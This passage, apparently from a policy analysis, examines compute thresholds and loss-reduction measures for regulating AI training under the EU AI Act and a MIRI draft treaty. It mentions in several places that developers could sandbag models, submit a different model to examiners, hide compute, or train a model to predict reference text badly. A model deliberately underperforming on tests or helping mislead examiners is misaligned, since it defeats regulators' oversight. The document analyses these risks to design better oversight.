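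Erben and colleagues do not count compute used for failed experiments or for generating reusable synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. They acknowledge that excluding synthetic data generation conflicts with a recital of the AI Act, which lists it among the activities that count. The exclusion also lets a developer use a lot of compute to have one model write text and report only the compute for training another model on it. Developers could also underreport compute by combining models. If a developer built one model from ten that had each taken 10²⁵ FLOP, the study's default would count only the largest single figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, although the total was 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could hide compute this way but see no evidence that the practice would become common.

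Developers would estimate total training compute by two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of training and the share of peak speed achieved. The other multiplies six by the number of parameters active at each step and the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. In a comparison of 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small when thresholds are ten times apart. To match that precision, a loss test at Chinchilla's scale would have to detect differences of about 0.01 nats.

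Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. A regulator who wants to follow the frontier has to raise the limit as training runs grow. MIRI wants to keep every model below a dangerous level, which would mean lowering the limit as algorithms improve.

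### Cost and benchmark scores as alternatives

A limit on training cost would measure much the same thing as a limit on compute. Erben and colleagues equate 10²⁵ FLOP with about $7 million. But the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after five years the same budget would buy 4.5 times as much. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include salaries and experiments. Erben and colleagues conclude that a cost limit is feasible but offers little advantage.

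Unlike compute, benchmark scores measure capability directly, but they vary with the wording of prompts, and most benchmarks cover narrow fields. A developer can also make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or submit a different model from the one it releases. A varied set of benchmarks with standard prompts would reduce some of these problems, but the scores would still be available only after training.

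Erben and colleagues did not assess loss as a threshold. Some of their objections to benchmarks would also apply to loss, including the risk that a developer submits the wrong model, but their objection about timing would be weaker.

### Objections to a compute limit

Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute limit. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and it believes the recent rate is much faster. Even at the threefold rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

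MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms and allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because capabilities could otherwise keep rising under a fixed FLOP limit. A loss limit would account for a better algorithm without such restrictions, once somebody used it. Restrictions might still be needed, though, because if efficiency kept improving, people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary computers, and examiners would not know which models to measure.

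Erben and colleagues also reply to the researcher Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. In their summary, she argued that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability because smaller models often outperform larger ones. They answer that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. That works for the EU, but they are conceding that compute alone cannot identify every model of concern. A treaty without a similar power would have no way to cover the models its threshold missed.

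Hooker found no clear scientific justification for either the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a 2023 US executive order. Erben and colleagues respond that regulators should choose the number that captures a set group of leading models. The threshold is then easier to justify, though as a decision about how many models a regulator can examine, not a finding about danger. They propose continuous review by an expert body to address Hooker's concern that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete.

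Erben and colleagues are less convincing on data quality and training techniques, which Hooker argued often drive capability. In one example from the study, fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original compute. They reply that regulators should adjust the threshold to reflect such gains. But a lower threshold would also catch developers who had made no such improvement, and they elsewhere treat lowering it as a last resort.

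Hooker's remaining complaint was that existing rules did not explain how to count compute for newer designs and low-precision arithmetic. Erben and colleagues propose standard methods and consider hardware-based estimates more reliable. Some designs would still change the count drastically. Networks with one-bit weights replace multiplications with additions, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula 6 × N × D could fall to 0.16. They derive that figure from energy use, so it is only a rough guide to the number of operations.

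A limit on training compute does not cover computation at the time of use. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer, or if software generates many answers and selects the best. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a rule for model developers, unless a developer uses the same techniques during training, in which case the compute counts. A smaller model might therefore still reach an advanced capability by running for longer, and a loss test has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement depends on large training runs remaining necessary, and they see OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that this may be changing.

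### Loss as evidence of undeclared compute

Loss could also help to enforce a compute limit without defining what counts as training. Researchers have used the loss that scaling laws predict to forecast benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues propose working backwards:

benchmark scores → test loss → training compute

A regulator could do this without access to the weights or to sensitive technical information. It could spot-check models that developers had declared to be well below the threshold, and look for large undeclared training runs. It would investigate a model that performed unusually well for its declared compute.

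In this third position, compute remains the legal test and loss is evidence about a run. A developer would break the law by exceeding the FLOP limit or misreporting its compute, but not by reaching a low loss alone. In the study's version, loss is only an intermediate step in the inference. An examiner with access to the model could measure loss directly and avoid the uncertainty that benchmarks add.

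Suppose a developer declares the same compute as Chinchilla, but its model's loss on the same text is 0.05 nats lower. That gap corresponds to 4.5 to 9 times the declared compute, depending on the scaling-law constants. It would justify questions but would not prove the declaration false, because a better algorithm could produce the same result. If efficiency improves threefold a year and the regulator does not update the curve it uses to estimate compute from loss, after two years an honest developer will appear to have used 9 times its declared compute.

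Checking a model's loss would work better under MIRI's agreement than under EU law. If the coalition managed to freeze algorithms, an unexpectedly low loss would point to undeclared compute, an unapproved technique or training on the test text. The first two would be violations, so inspectors would have good reason to look at the run even without knowing which explanation was right. A normal loss would be much weaker evidence of compliance, since a developer could have wasted its extra compute or made the model underperform on purpose.

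## How cumulative loss reduction would be counted

A law that defined training by cumulative loss reduction would need a running total, whereas a regulator needs only one loss reading from the finished model to question a developer's compute figures. Loss can rise when a developer changes the data or fine-tunes the model on narrow material, and then fall again, so "cumulative" could mean several things. A developer could comply with the law under one meaning and break it under another.

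### Net change, total decreases and the lowest point

Suppose an examiner measures a model five times on the same reference data and gets 2.50, 2.30, 2.42, 2.28 and 2.35 nats per token. With L₀ for the first reading and Lₙ for the last, there are three simple totals:

net change = L₀ − Lₙ

sum of decreases = Σ max(0, Lᵢ₋₁ − Lᵢ)

start to lowest point = L₀ − min Lᵢ

The loss starts at 2.50 and ends at 2.35, so the net change is a reduction of 0.15 nats. The sum of decreases counts only the two falls, 0.20 and 0.14, which gives 0.34. The reduction from the start to the lowest point is 0.22. With a limit of 0.20 nats, the developer would comply only if the law counted the net change. With a limit of 0.30, the developer would break the law only if it counted the sum of decreases.

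Net change measures the final model, but developers keep checkpoints, so they can still deploy the one with a loss of 2.28 or resume training from it. A developer close to a limit could finish with a short round of training that makes the loss worse, pass the inspection, and then return to the earlier checkpoint. Counting the reduction to the lowest loss reached prevents this, because a later rise in loss never reduces the total.

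Summing the decreases also prevents it, but this method counts a return to an earlier loss as new progress. When the loss falls from 2.42 to 2.28, the first 0.12 nats only bring the model back to the 2.30 it had already reached. One could defend counting them because the recovery took training work, but a legislature that wants to measure work can count compute instead.

All three totals also depend on when the examiner measures:

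| Way of counting | All five readings | First, third and fifth only |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum of decreases | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Start to lowest point | 0.22 | 0.15 |

With three readings, the loss seems to fall smoothly, and the examiner misses the checkpoint at 2.28. A developer who knew the schedule could keep the best checkpoint produced between two readings.

### Random error and the number of measurements

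Measuring more often would catch such checkpoints, but it inflates the sum of decreases. Suppose the examiner draws a fresh sample of text for each measurement, so that every reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two successive readings then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, even if the model has not changed. Half of these differences look like decreases. Counting the other half as zero, the average decrease per measurement is

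√2σ / √(2π) = σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

If σ is 0.001 nats, 10,000 measurements of an unchanged model would add about 5.6 nats to the counted loss reduction. That is roughly a hundred times the reduction expected from a tenfold increase in Chinchilla's compute.

Measuring loss with a standard error of 0.001 nats requires a large sample. The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, uses a validation text of about ten million tokens. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of about 3 nats and are independent, the average loss on a fresh sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.0009 nats. Losses on tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error would be larger.

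The other two totals are much less sensitive to measurement noise. Net change has an error of about 1.4σ no matter how often the examiner measures the loss. The lowest of 10,000 readings lies about 3.9σ below the true loss, which would overstate the fall by only 0.004 nats.

Using the same text every time removes the sampling error, so an unchanged model gets the same score. But a model in training changes at every step, and its loss on a fixed text rises and falls with each batch. An examiner who adds up the decreases after every step will therefore get a larger total than one who measures every hundred steps, so a law that used this total would have to fix the measurement schedule as well as the text. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) fixes both for AI agents that compete in the speedrun. The grader requires the average loss to be measured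 over exactly 10,485,760 tokens, every 125 steps and at the end, and fails any program that changes the tokens or the interval.

Frequent measurement also takes a lot of time. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a record run, in a similar contest for models of relational databases, that spent 183 seconds on verification and 123 on training. The contest's original program ran the check only once every 500 updates, so its time to the target loss is an upper bound. Checks would take up a smaller share of a frontier run, which lasts far longer, but the examiner would still have to weigh the time spent on checks against the resolution of the measurements.

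A minimum step size would remove most of the false decreases. According to documentation on Mintlify, a contest that OpenAI sponsored in spring 2026 required a new record to beat the current best by 0.005 nats. With fresh samples and a σ of 0.001, a false decrease that large between two readings of an unchanged model would occur about twice in 10,000 comparisons, adding about 0.01 nats in total instead of 5.6. However, if the examiner compared each reading only with the previous one, a developer could keep improving by 0.004 nats at a time without adding to the total. The contest avoids this by comparing each entry with the best result so far. A regulator who did the same would in effect measure the drop from the starting loss to the lowest loss, with a margin for error.

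### The area under the loss curve

A fourth total comes from data compression. A sender wants to transmit a text to a receiver in as few bits as possible, and both start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece using the model's predictions, both train their copies on that piece, and they repeat this with the next. Each piece takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. This is the model's loss on that piece, so the length of the whole message is the area under the loss curve.

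Statisticians call this prequential coding. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) traces it to work by Dawid in 1984 and applies it to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The method compressed the digits' labels to 4.10 kilobits, about 2 per cent of their original size.

To estimate how much the model has learned, researchers subtract what the same data would have cost under the finished model. What remains is the area above the final loss:

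area = Σ (loss of model i on piece i − loss of final model on piece i)

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this area as a rough estimate of "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Formally, they consider all programs P that can predict the data X within a time limit and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

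The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on the output of cellular automata, which are simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. With a repetitive rule the loss soon stopped falling, and with an unpredictable one it never fell, so both areas were small. With a rule that produced complex but learnable patterns, the loss fell for a long time and the area was large.

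The area can also be larger when the final loss is worse. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, some with the final board before the moves and others with the moves first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and led to a higher loss, but the estimated epiplexity was larger. After fine-tuning, the board-first models were also better at evaluating positions, which none of the three simple totals would have shown.

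The area has a serious defect as a legal measure, though, because it is smaller for a model that learns faster. Two models might both go from 2.50 to 2.35 nats per token over four equal stretches of training. If the first drops to 2.35 after one stretch, its area is 0.15 nats per token times the number of tokens in a stretch. If the second stays at 2.50 until the end of the last stretch, its area is 0.60 times the same number. A developer with a better algorithm would therefore reach the same loss with a smaller total, although one of the main arguments for a loss test is that it accounts for better algorithms.

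The area also depends on the measurement schedule. For the series that begins at 2.50 and ends at 2.35, the area is 0.15 − 0.05 + 0.07 − 0.07 = 0.10 nats per token times the tokens in one interval. An examiner who used only the first and third readings, and let each stand for two intervals, would get 0.44. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats the number of blocks as a free choice, which researchers usually make to save computation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that the strictest version would retrain a model from scratch for every new sample. Unlike the sum of decreases, the area approaches a definite value as the intervals get shorter, because random errors above and below the curve largely cancel.

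Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the area is a heuristic. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it may not be a bound itself, and the argument behind it does not guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. The area also measures learning from the training text. An examiner could draw the same curve for a fixed reference text, but the resulting area would no longer be the length of a message.

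### Why small models have the largest reductions

Any total that starts from random weights gives small experiments very high scores. *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific research, reports a NanoGPT speedrun record of 95.2 seconds on eight H100 chips. The program has to bring the model's loss below 3.28 nats per token. A uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so the run removes about 7.5 nats. A run with ten times Chinchilla's compute would end only 0.05 to 0.07 nats below Chinchilla. The speedrun's reduction is about a hundred times larger, and differences in text and tokenizer are far too small to explain that gap. Ranking the two runs by compute would reverse their order, because the larger run would use millions of times as many operations.

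A limit of a few nats would cover hobbyists, while one high enough to exclude them would hardly distinguish Chinchilla from its successors. Adding up reductions across all of a developer's models would make the problem worse, so a loss total only makes sense for one model and its predecessors. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI coding agents carried out about 10,000 small runs in two weeks and cut the training steps needed from 2,990 to 2,930. The runs took about 14,000 chip-hours, or very roughly a thirtieth of Chinchilla's compute. If each run removed 7 nats, the total would be 70,000 nats, even though none of the models would be any better than the small one the agents started with.

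The area avoids the problem. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the scaling-law version of the calculation gives about 61 billion nats for Chinchilla and about twice that for a run with ten times the compute. But much of the increase comes from training on 3.2 times as many tokens, which a regulator could count directly.

### Three ways to correct for scale

The simplest correction is to count only the part of a reduction that falls below a set loss level. MIRI's draft treaty requires no report for training runs below 10²² FLOP. On the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would reach a loss of about 2.14 nats per token. If the count began at that loss, the speedrun model would score zero, Chinchilla would score 0.17, and a run with ten times Chinchilla's compute would score 0.22.

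This protects small projects, but differences in loss at the frontier remain as small as before. The band MIRI would monitor, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, covers a hundredfold range of compute but only 0.18 nats of loss. About 0.11 of that comes from the first tenfold increase and 0.07 from the second. The notes to Article IV on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention possible carve-outs with a presumption of approval for some runs in this band. Drafters could write a similar exception into a loss rule, but they would have to define it in hundredths of a nat.

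A cut-off also makes the rule much less cumulative. If the examiner counts from the cut-off of 2.14 to the model's lowest loss, the total is the difference between the two, regardless of how the loss changed in between. The law would then limit how low a model's loss may go. That may be the most practical version of the idea, but the limit would have to suit the chosen reference data, and a developer could train a model as much as it liked while the loss stayed above the limit.

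The second correction, effective compute, treats small and large models alike. It depends on a curve that converts loss into compute, and Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that the data often don't determine a single curve. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute these curves implied for the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The search could have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges may be wider.

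Some of this disagreement came from poor optimisation. The standard procedure produced fitting errors between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest achievable. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose errors were provably within 1 per cent of the minimum but whose implied compute differed 74.6-fold. The curve a researcher gets depends on incidental choices, such as where the fitting software starts its search. In a treaty negotiation, each side could pick settings that produced a favourable curve without making a mistake.

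However, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page for one model in an openly trained series, reports a preregistered forecast that predicted the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run to within 0.2 per cent, using runs that took 300 times less compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, that error corresponds to about 11 per cent of the compute, which would be accurate enough for a fourfold threshold. Marin used one fixed training recipe, as a regulator with an official baseline would. But Marin's runs were also among the four sets that Mlodozeniec and Frei tested, so a successful forecast does not mean that the data left only one plausible curve.

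The range of the baseline models also limits how far the fit can be extrapolated. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page on later training of the same series, lets readers remove the largest runs from the fit. As more are removed, the predictions for bigger models get worse, and eventually the fit fails. A regulator could rely on effective compute over the range where it had trained baseline models, and perhaps somewhat beyond, but basing a criminal offence or a treaty violation on a curve extended 300-fold would be unwise.

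The third correction measures progress relative to the irreducible loss E. Instead of subtracting the later loss L₁ from the earlier loss L₀, the examiner would calculate

ln[(L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E)]

Measuring loss reduction as a share of the removable loss almost entirely removes the effect of scale, according to the refitted constants. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.33 nats for a model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, and by 0.05 nats for Chinchilla. Both reductions are about 34 per cent of the removable loss, so the two runs get almost the same score.

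This correction is hard to apply because nobody can measure E, the loss floor. Suppose a successor to Chinchilla reduces the loss from 1.974 to 1.921. If the floor is 1.82, the developer has eliminated 34 per cent of the removable loss. If it is 1.69, as originally estimated, the share is 19 per cent and the score is half as large. Varying E by one standard error either side of the refitted value gives shares from 28 to 42 per cent. A model whose loss fell below the official floor would have no score, because the logarithm would be undefined. The uncertainty is greatest near the floor, so the correction works worst for the models with the lowest loss, which matter most.

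### Where the count starts

If the count begins at random weights, a newcomer that trains a model as good as Chinchilla accumulates more than 8 nats, while a company that already has such a model starts its next project at zero. If the count begins at each developer's best model on the day the law takes effect, it favours companies that trained heavily before that day. A common starting level, such as a cut-off or the loss of the best public model, treats newcomers and established companies alike. Developers might still dispute the measurement, but they would have no reason to present an old model as a new one or the reverse.

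The count also has to carry over from one update to the next. Under a limit of 0.05 nats per update, a developer could release ten updates of 0.01 nats each and improve by 0.10 nats without reaching the limit. MIRI's draft has the same gap, since each run has its own FLOP limit. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) notes that prequential coding suits models that keep learning, because its total accumulates with every observation. Using such a total removes the need for a rule on where one training run ends and the next begins.

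Carrying over the sum of decreases, however, would penalise ordinary maintenance. Suppose each release begins with fine-tuning that raises the loss on the reference data by 0.05 nats, and the developer then brings the loss back down by training on general text. After twenty releases, the decreases add up to 1 nat, although the model predicts the reference data only as well as it did at the start. Measuring the reduction from a fixed starting loss to the lowest loss reached would give zero.

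Merged models complicate the history further. Suppose one team trains a base model from a loss of 2.10 to 2.00, another trains the same base model to 2.02, and somebody averages the two sets of weights to get a model at 1.97. The teams' reductions are 0.10 and 0.08, and the merged model is 0.03 better than its better parent. Adding all three gives 0.21, although the loss has fallen by only 0.13 since the base model. If the law counted only the last step, the developer could keep merging models and never account for the training behind them. With a common starting level, the examiner can measure the merged model directly, without tracing which models it came from.

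Distillation makes it harder to decide where to start counting, because the student may have new weights but learn only what its teacher had already learned. Suppose the teacher has a loss of 1.97 and the student, starting from random weights, reaches 1.98. The student has reduced its loss by more than 8 nats from its own starting point but has not improved on the teacher's loss.

The compression literature offers a way to count what passes from teacher to student. In a method called requential coding, Finzi and colleagues train the student at each step on text sampled from the teacher. The cost of the step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how much worse the student predicts the teacher's output than the teacher does:

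total ≈ Σ KL(teacher at step i ‖ student at step i)

This teacher-student estimate is more rigorous than the area under a single loss curve, but it is typically two to ten times slower to compute. The two estimates mostly rank datasets in a similar order, though the single-curve figure is usually several times larger. The drawback for a regulator is that the total depends on the choice of teachers. Finzi and colleagues keep the total low by choosing teacher checkpoints that are never far ahead of the student. A developer could do the same to reduce the total counted under the law and still finish with the same student.

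Prequential totals also depend on the starting model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) encodes the first label with the initial model's predictions, so the result describes a dataset relative to a particular model and learning algorithm. A developer who started with a copy of a well-trained model would record a much smaller total than one who started with random weights and trained on the same text.

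If every model were measured from the same starting loss, all of a distilled student's reduction below that level would count, even if the student were slightly worse than its teacher. That suits a law meant to limit how many developers have capable models. If the law were meant only to stop the best models from improving, the legislature would have to start the count at the best existing model's loss and decide whether that starting level moves when a developer outside its jurisdiction trains a better model.

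## Which reference data, and how the loss on it is measured

Every method of adding up loss reductions needs a text to measure them on. The choice matters because training can lower a model's loss on one text while raising it on another. If a law set a limit in nats but didn't specify the text, a developer and an examiner could both measure correctly and still disagree about whether the developer had complied.

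### How one update can lower one loss and raise another

Suppose a developer trains a model on corpus A. Gradient descent changes the weights by −α × g_A, where α is the learning rate and g_A is the gradient, the list of slopes ∂L/∂w for every weight on that corpus. If the step is small, the loss on another corpus, B, changes by about

ΔL_B ≈ −α (g_A · g_B)

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. Both losses fall if it is positive, but the loss on B rises if it is negative. For example, in a model with two weights, slopes of 3 and 1 on A, slopes of −2 and 1 on B, and α = 0.01, the update lowers the loss on A by 0.10 and raises the loss on B by 0.05.

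The slopes conflict when similar passages continue differently in the two corpora. After the word "import", a computer program probably continues with the name of a code library, and a trade report with "duties". The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other, unless the model can use the earlier text to distinguish the two kinds of document.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured the effect by training small open models on 40 million tokens of new text. Korean text raised the average loss of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on other domains by 0.63 nats. Code raised it by 0.18 and mathematics by 0.03. Much of the rise came from tokens that were rare or absent in the new text. At each position, training lowers the score of every token that does not occur there, so a token that never occurs is only pushed down. These pushes are tiny,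 but Adam, a common training algorithm, turns them into full-sized steps because they always point the same way. Changing one Adam setting for the output layer removed 39 to 68 per cent of the rise in seven tests with Korean text, generally without reducing what the models learned.

Mixing some of the original training data into the fine-tuning data also reduces forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 domains and found that mixing in 1 per cent of original data prevented most of the forgetting. Their fitted formula implies that fine-tuning the largest model on 30 million tokens of mathematics raises its loss on the original data by about 0.20 nats without this mixing and by less than 0.07 with it. A developer therefore has considerable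 control over how far the second loss rises.

### An example in which the weights decide

Suppose the reference data consists of web text and computer code, and the law counts an update as training if it lowers the weighted average loss by at least 0.05 nats. A developer specialises a model in programming, which lowers its loss on code from 1.20 to 1.08 but raises its loss on web text from 2.00 to 2.04.

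| Weight of web text | Weight of code | Change in average loss | Counts as training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.008 | No |
| 50% | 50% | −0.040 | No |
| 20% | 80% | −0.088 | Yes |

The update counts only if web text has a weight below about 44 per cent. The result also depends on whether the developer keeps the model from getting worse at web text. If the developer had mixed in enough old web text to hold the loss on web text at 2.00, the equally weighted average would have fallen by 0.06 and the update would have counted. By letting that loss rise, the developer stays within the limit with a model that is just as good at code.

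Counting each corpus separately would close this loophole, because a rise in loss on one corpus could no longer offset a fall on another. The fall of 0.12 on code would count regardless of the web loss. But each additional corpus would add another limit that the developer could exceed, so the number of corpora would have to stay small.

### How much the loss varies between sources

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures loss on 546 domains of English and code, drawn from 16 sources. They trained six models with a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens, changing only the training corpus. The model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another that covered overlapping material. Those figures correspond to losses of 2.6 and 12.9 nats, and the second is worse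 than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess.

The likely cause is formatting. The second set contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset papers, and C4's filters remove text that does not look like natural language. A regulator who chose that set would have measured mainly whether a developer had trained on LaTeX.

Outliers like this are a reason to average losses instead of perplexities. The set was one of seven domains in its source. If the other six each had a perplexity of 14, the average perplexity would be about 56,000. The average loss would be 4.1 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 60.

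More training did not always help either. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains, and a model trained on a similar web corpus got worse on 43. The other four models almost always improved. Magnusson and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models did better than smaller ones on every domain, but the gain was typically about twice as large on the most improved domain as on the least improved.

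If a rule does not specify weights, each kind of text is weighted by its share of the corpus's tokens. Paloma takes roughly equal samples from its domains, and 167 of them are fields of academic writing from one source, so that source supplies 27 per cent of all the tokens. A set of 100 programming languages supplies another 16 per cent. The web pages in C4 supply less than 2 per cent, although web pages make up most of a typical training corpus.

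Common words also dominate any average over tokens. In one Paloma analysis, 5 per cent of the vocabulary accounted for about half the total loss. A model could therefore learn many rare technical terms with little effect on the average loss.

### What determines how loss carries over

If loss on one corpus reliably predicted loss on the others, the choice of corpus would matter much less. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for such a relation by training 528 models on six datasets. For models trained on the same data, they found that

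L_B ≈ K × (L_A − E_A)^κ + E_B

Here L_A and L_B are a model's losses on the two datasets. E_A and E_B are the lowest losses the model could reach on each with unlimited training on its own data, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curves also predicted the results of models trained with 20 times as much compute.

For models trained on web text with little or no code, improvement on the web text brought diminishing returns on code. E_B could also be well above the loss that training directly on B would reach. Limiting web loss would therefore control programming ability only weakly, since a developer could get a low loss on code without a record-low loss on web text.

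*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) examined what determines the curve, using more than 6,000 checkpoints and changing one feature of training at a time. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture had only a small effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost none.

The table compares three of their models, which shared a design and had each been trained on about 8 billion tokens. Each had 417 million parameters. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, and The Pile is a mixture that includes papers and code. MMLU is an exam in academic and professional subjects, and the last column gives the loss on its correct answers.

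| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on The Pile | Average over five general corpora | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.58 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.46 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 5.33 |

On reference data combining FineWeb-Edu and The Pile, the first model would have a lower loss than the second only if FineWeb-Edu had a weight above 73 per cent. The first and third models have the same average loss over five general corpora, but their losses on the exam answers differ by about 3 nats. A law based on that average would treat them as equal. A compute limit would too, because the two models took practically the same compute to train.

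When two developers use the same training data, a regulator can get a good estimate of how their models compare on other text from their losses on one reference corpus. But developers choose their own data and rarely disclose it in full, so the regulator would have to measure loss directly on each kind of text that matters for the law.

### Choosing the texts

General web text is the easiest reference data to collect in bulk, and developers can forecast their loss on it because it is the closest to their pre-training data. But it is also the most likely to miss specialised training. If it were the only reference data, a company could make an existing model much better at programming without any measured reduction in loss.

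Code and mathematics come closer to the abilities that regulators worry about, such as automated AI research. However, reference code is hard to keep out of a training set. Magnusson and colleagues removed training documents that shared a paragraph with their test data, but they gave up on doing this for code because its lines are short and programmers often repeat them.

Loss on an English corpus would largely fail to reflect training in another language. In the Korean experiments, it would have risen while the models were learning. A treaty that included China would need at least Chinese text as well. But losses in different languages can't simply be compared. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) notes that perplexities in different languages are not comparable when the text is divided differently. Measuring loss per byte does not fully solve this, because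 a Korean syllable usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Each language would therefore need its own starting loss and limit.

Images and sound need separate rules. A system that generates images by gradually removing noise does not assign probabilities to tokens, and researchers can usually calculate only a bound on its loss. Much of the information in a photograph is fine detail that viewers barely notice, so a large fall in loss could reflect better prediction of camera noise. Loss on a text corpus would not measure improvements in image and sound systems, so a law that relied on it would have to cover only language models or use another measure for other systems.

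Loss on a corpus of hazardous texts, such as those on virology or computer intrusion, would measure the risk more directly. Using such a corpus would also give developers a reason to leave this material out of training, which is presumably what a regulator wants. But a good corpus would be useful to anyone planning an attack, so the examiner would have to guard it. Because little suitable text exists, a few leaked or widely quoted documents could shift the average loss. Magnusson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model that fits a domain better is also more skilled in it. A regulator would also need separate evidence that lower loss on any text means greater danger.

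### Leaked text and memorisation

Even a small leak of reference text into the training data matters when comparing leading models, because their losses differ little. Training Chinchilla with ten times the compute would lower its loss of 1.97 nats by only about 0.05. The model would show the same reduction if it memorised 2.7 per cent of the reference text perfectly, so that its loss on those passages fell to zero, and predicted the rest no better.

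Recent evidence suggests that leaks of this size are realistic. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue past its answer. They counted a leak only if the model wrote out a different test item, absent from the input, in full and with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a science test. In one case it copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA.

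When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85 to 69, taking it from first place to last. That correction is severe, since ERNIE might have solved some of the items anyway. The method also misses text that a model has memorised but does not write out. Detecting memorisation from loss alone is harder still, because a low loss on a passage could also mean that the passage is easy to predict.

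In *LeakScale*, a controlled experiment on the effect of a leak, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four options and a secret fact that determined which was correct. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two versions, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Training on the facts raised accuracy on the corresponding tasks by 3 to 11 percentage points, and the gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. The experiment measured accuracy rather than loss, but the result suggests that a regulator could not undo a leak by paraphrasing the reference text.

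If reference text leaks into the training data, it usually harms a developer subject to a limit on training, because it makes the counted loss reduction larger. On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, developers gain from a leak that improves their score. A developer subject to a loss limit would therefore want to keep the reference text out of its training data, and the law could require this. Few documents would have to be removed. When Magnusson and colleagues removed every document that shared a paragraph of at least 13 words or symbols with their non-code test data, each of six training corpora lost between 0.002 and 2.8 per cent of its documents.

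The greater danger with a public text is that the developer might use it to make a model look worse, either by filtering everything similar out of the training data or by training the model to predict those passages badly. The loss would stay above the limit while the model improved on everything else.

### Public, secret and ageing texts

A secret text would prevent that kind of targeting, but the developer could not check the figure used to decide whether it has broken the law. It could not measure its own checkpoints during a run, confirm that the examiner had used the same text for a rival, or object that the text was full of badly formatted documents like those on which the C4 model did badly. A state that suspected the other side of choosing the text to its own advantage could not find out whether it had.

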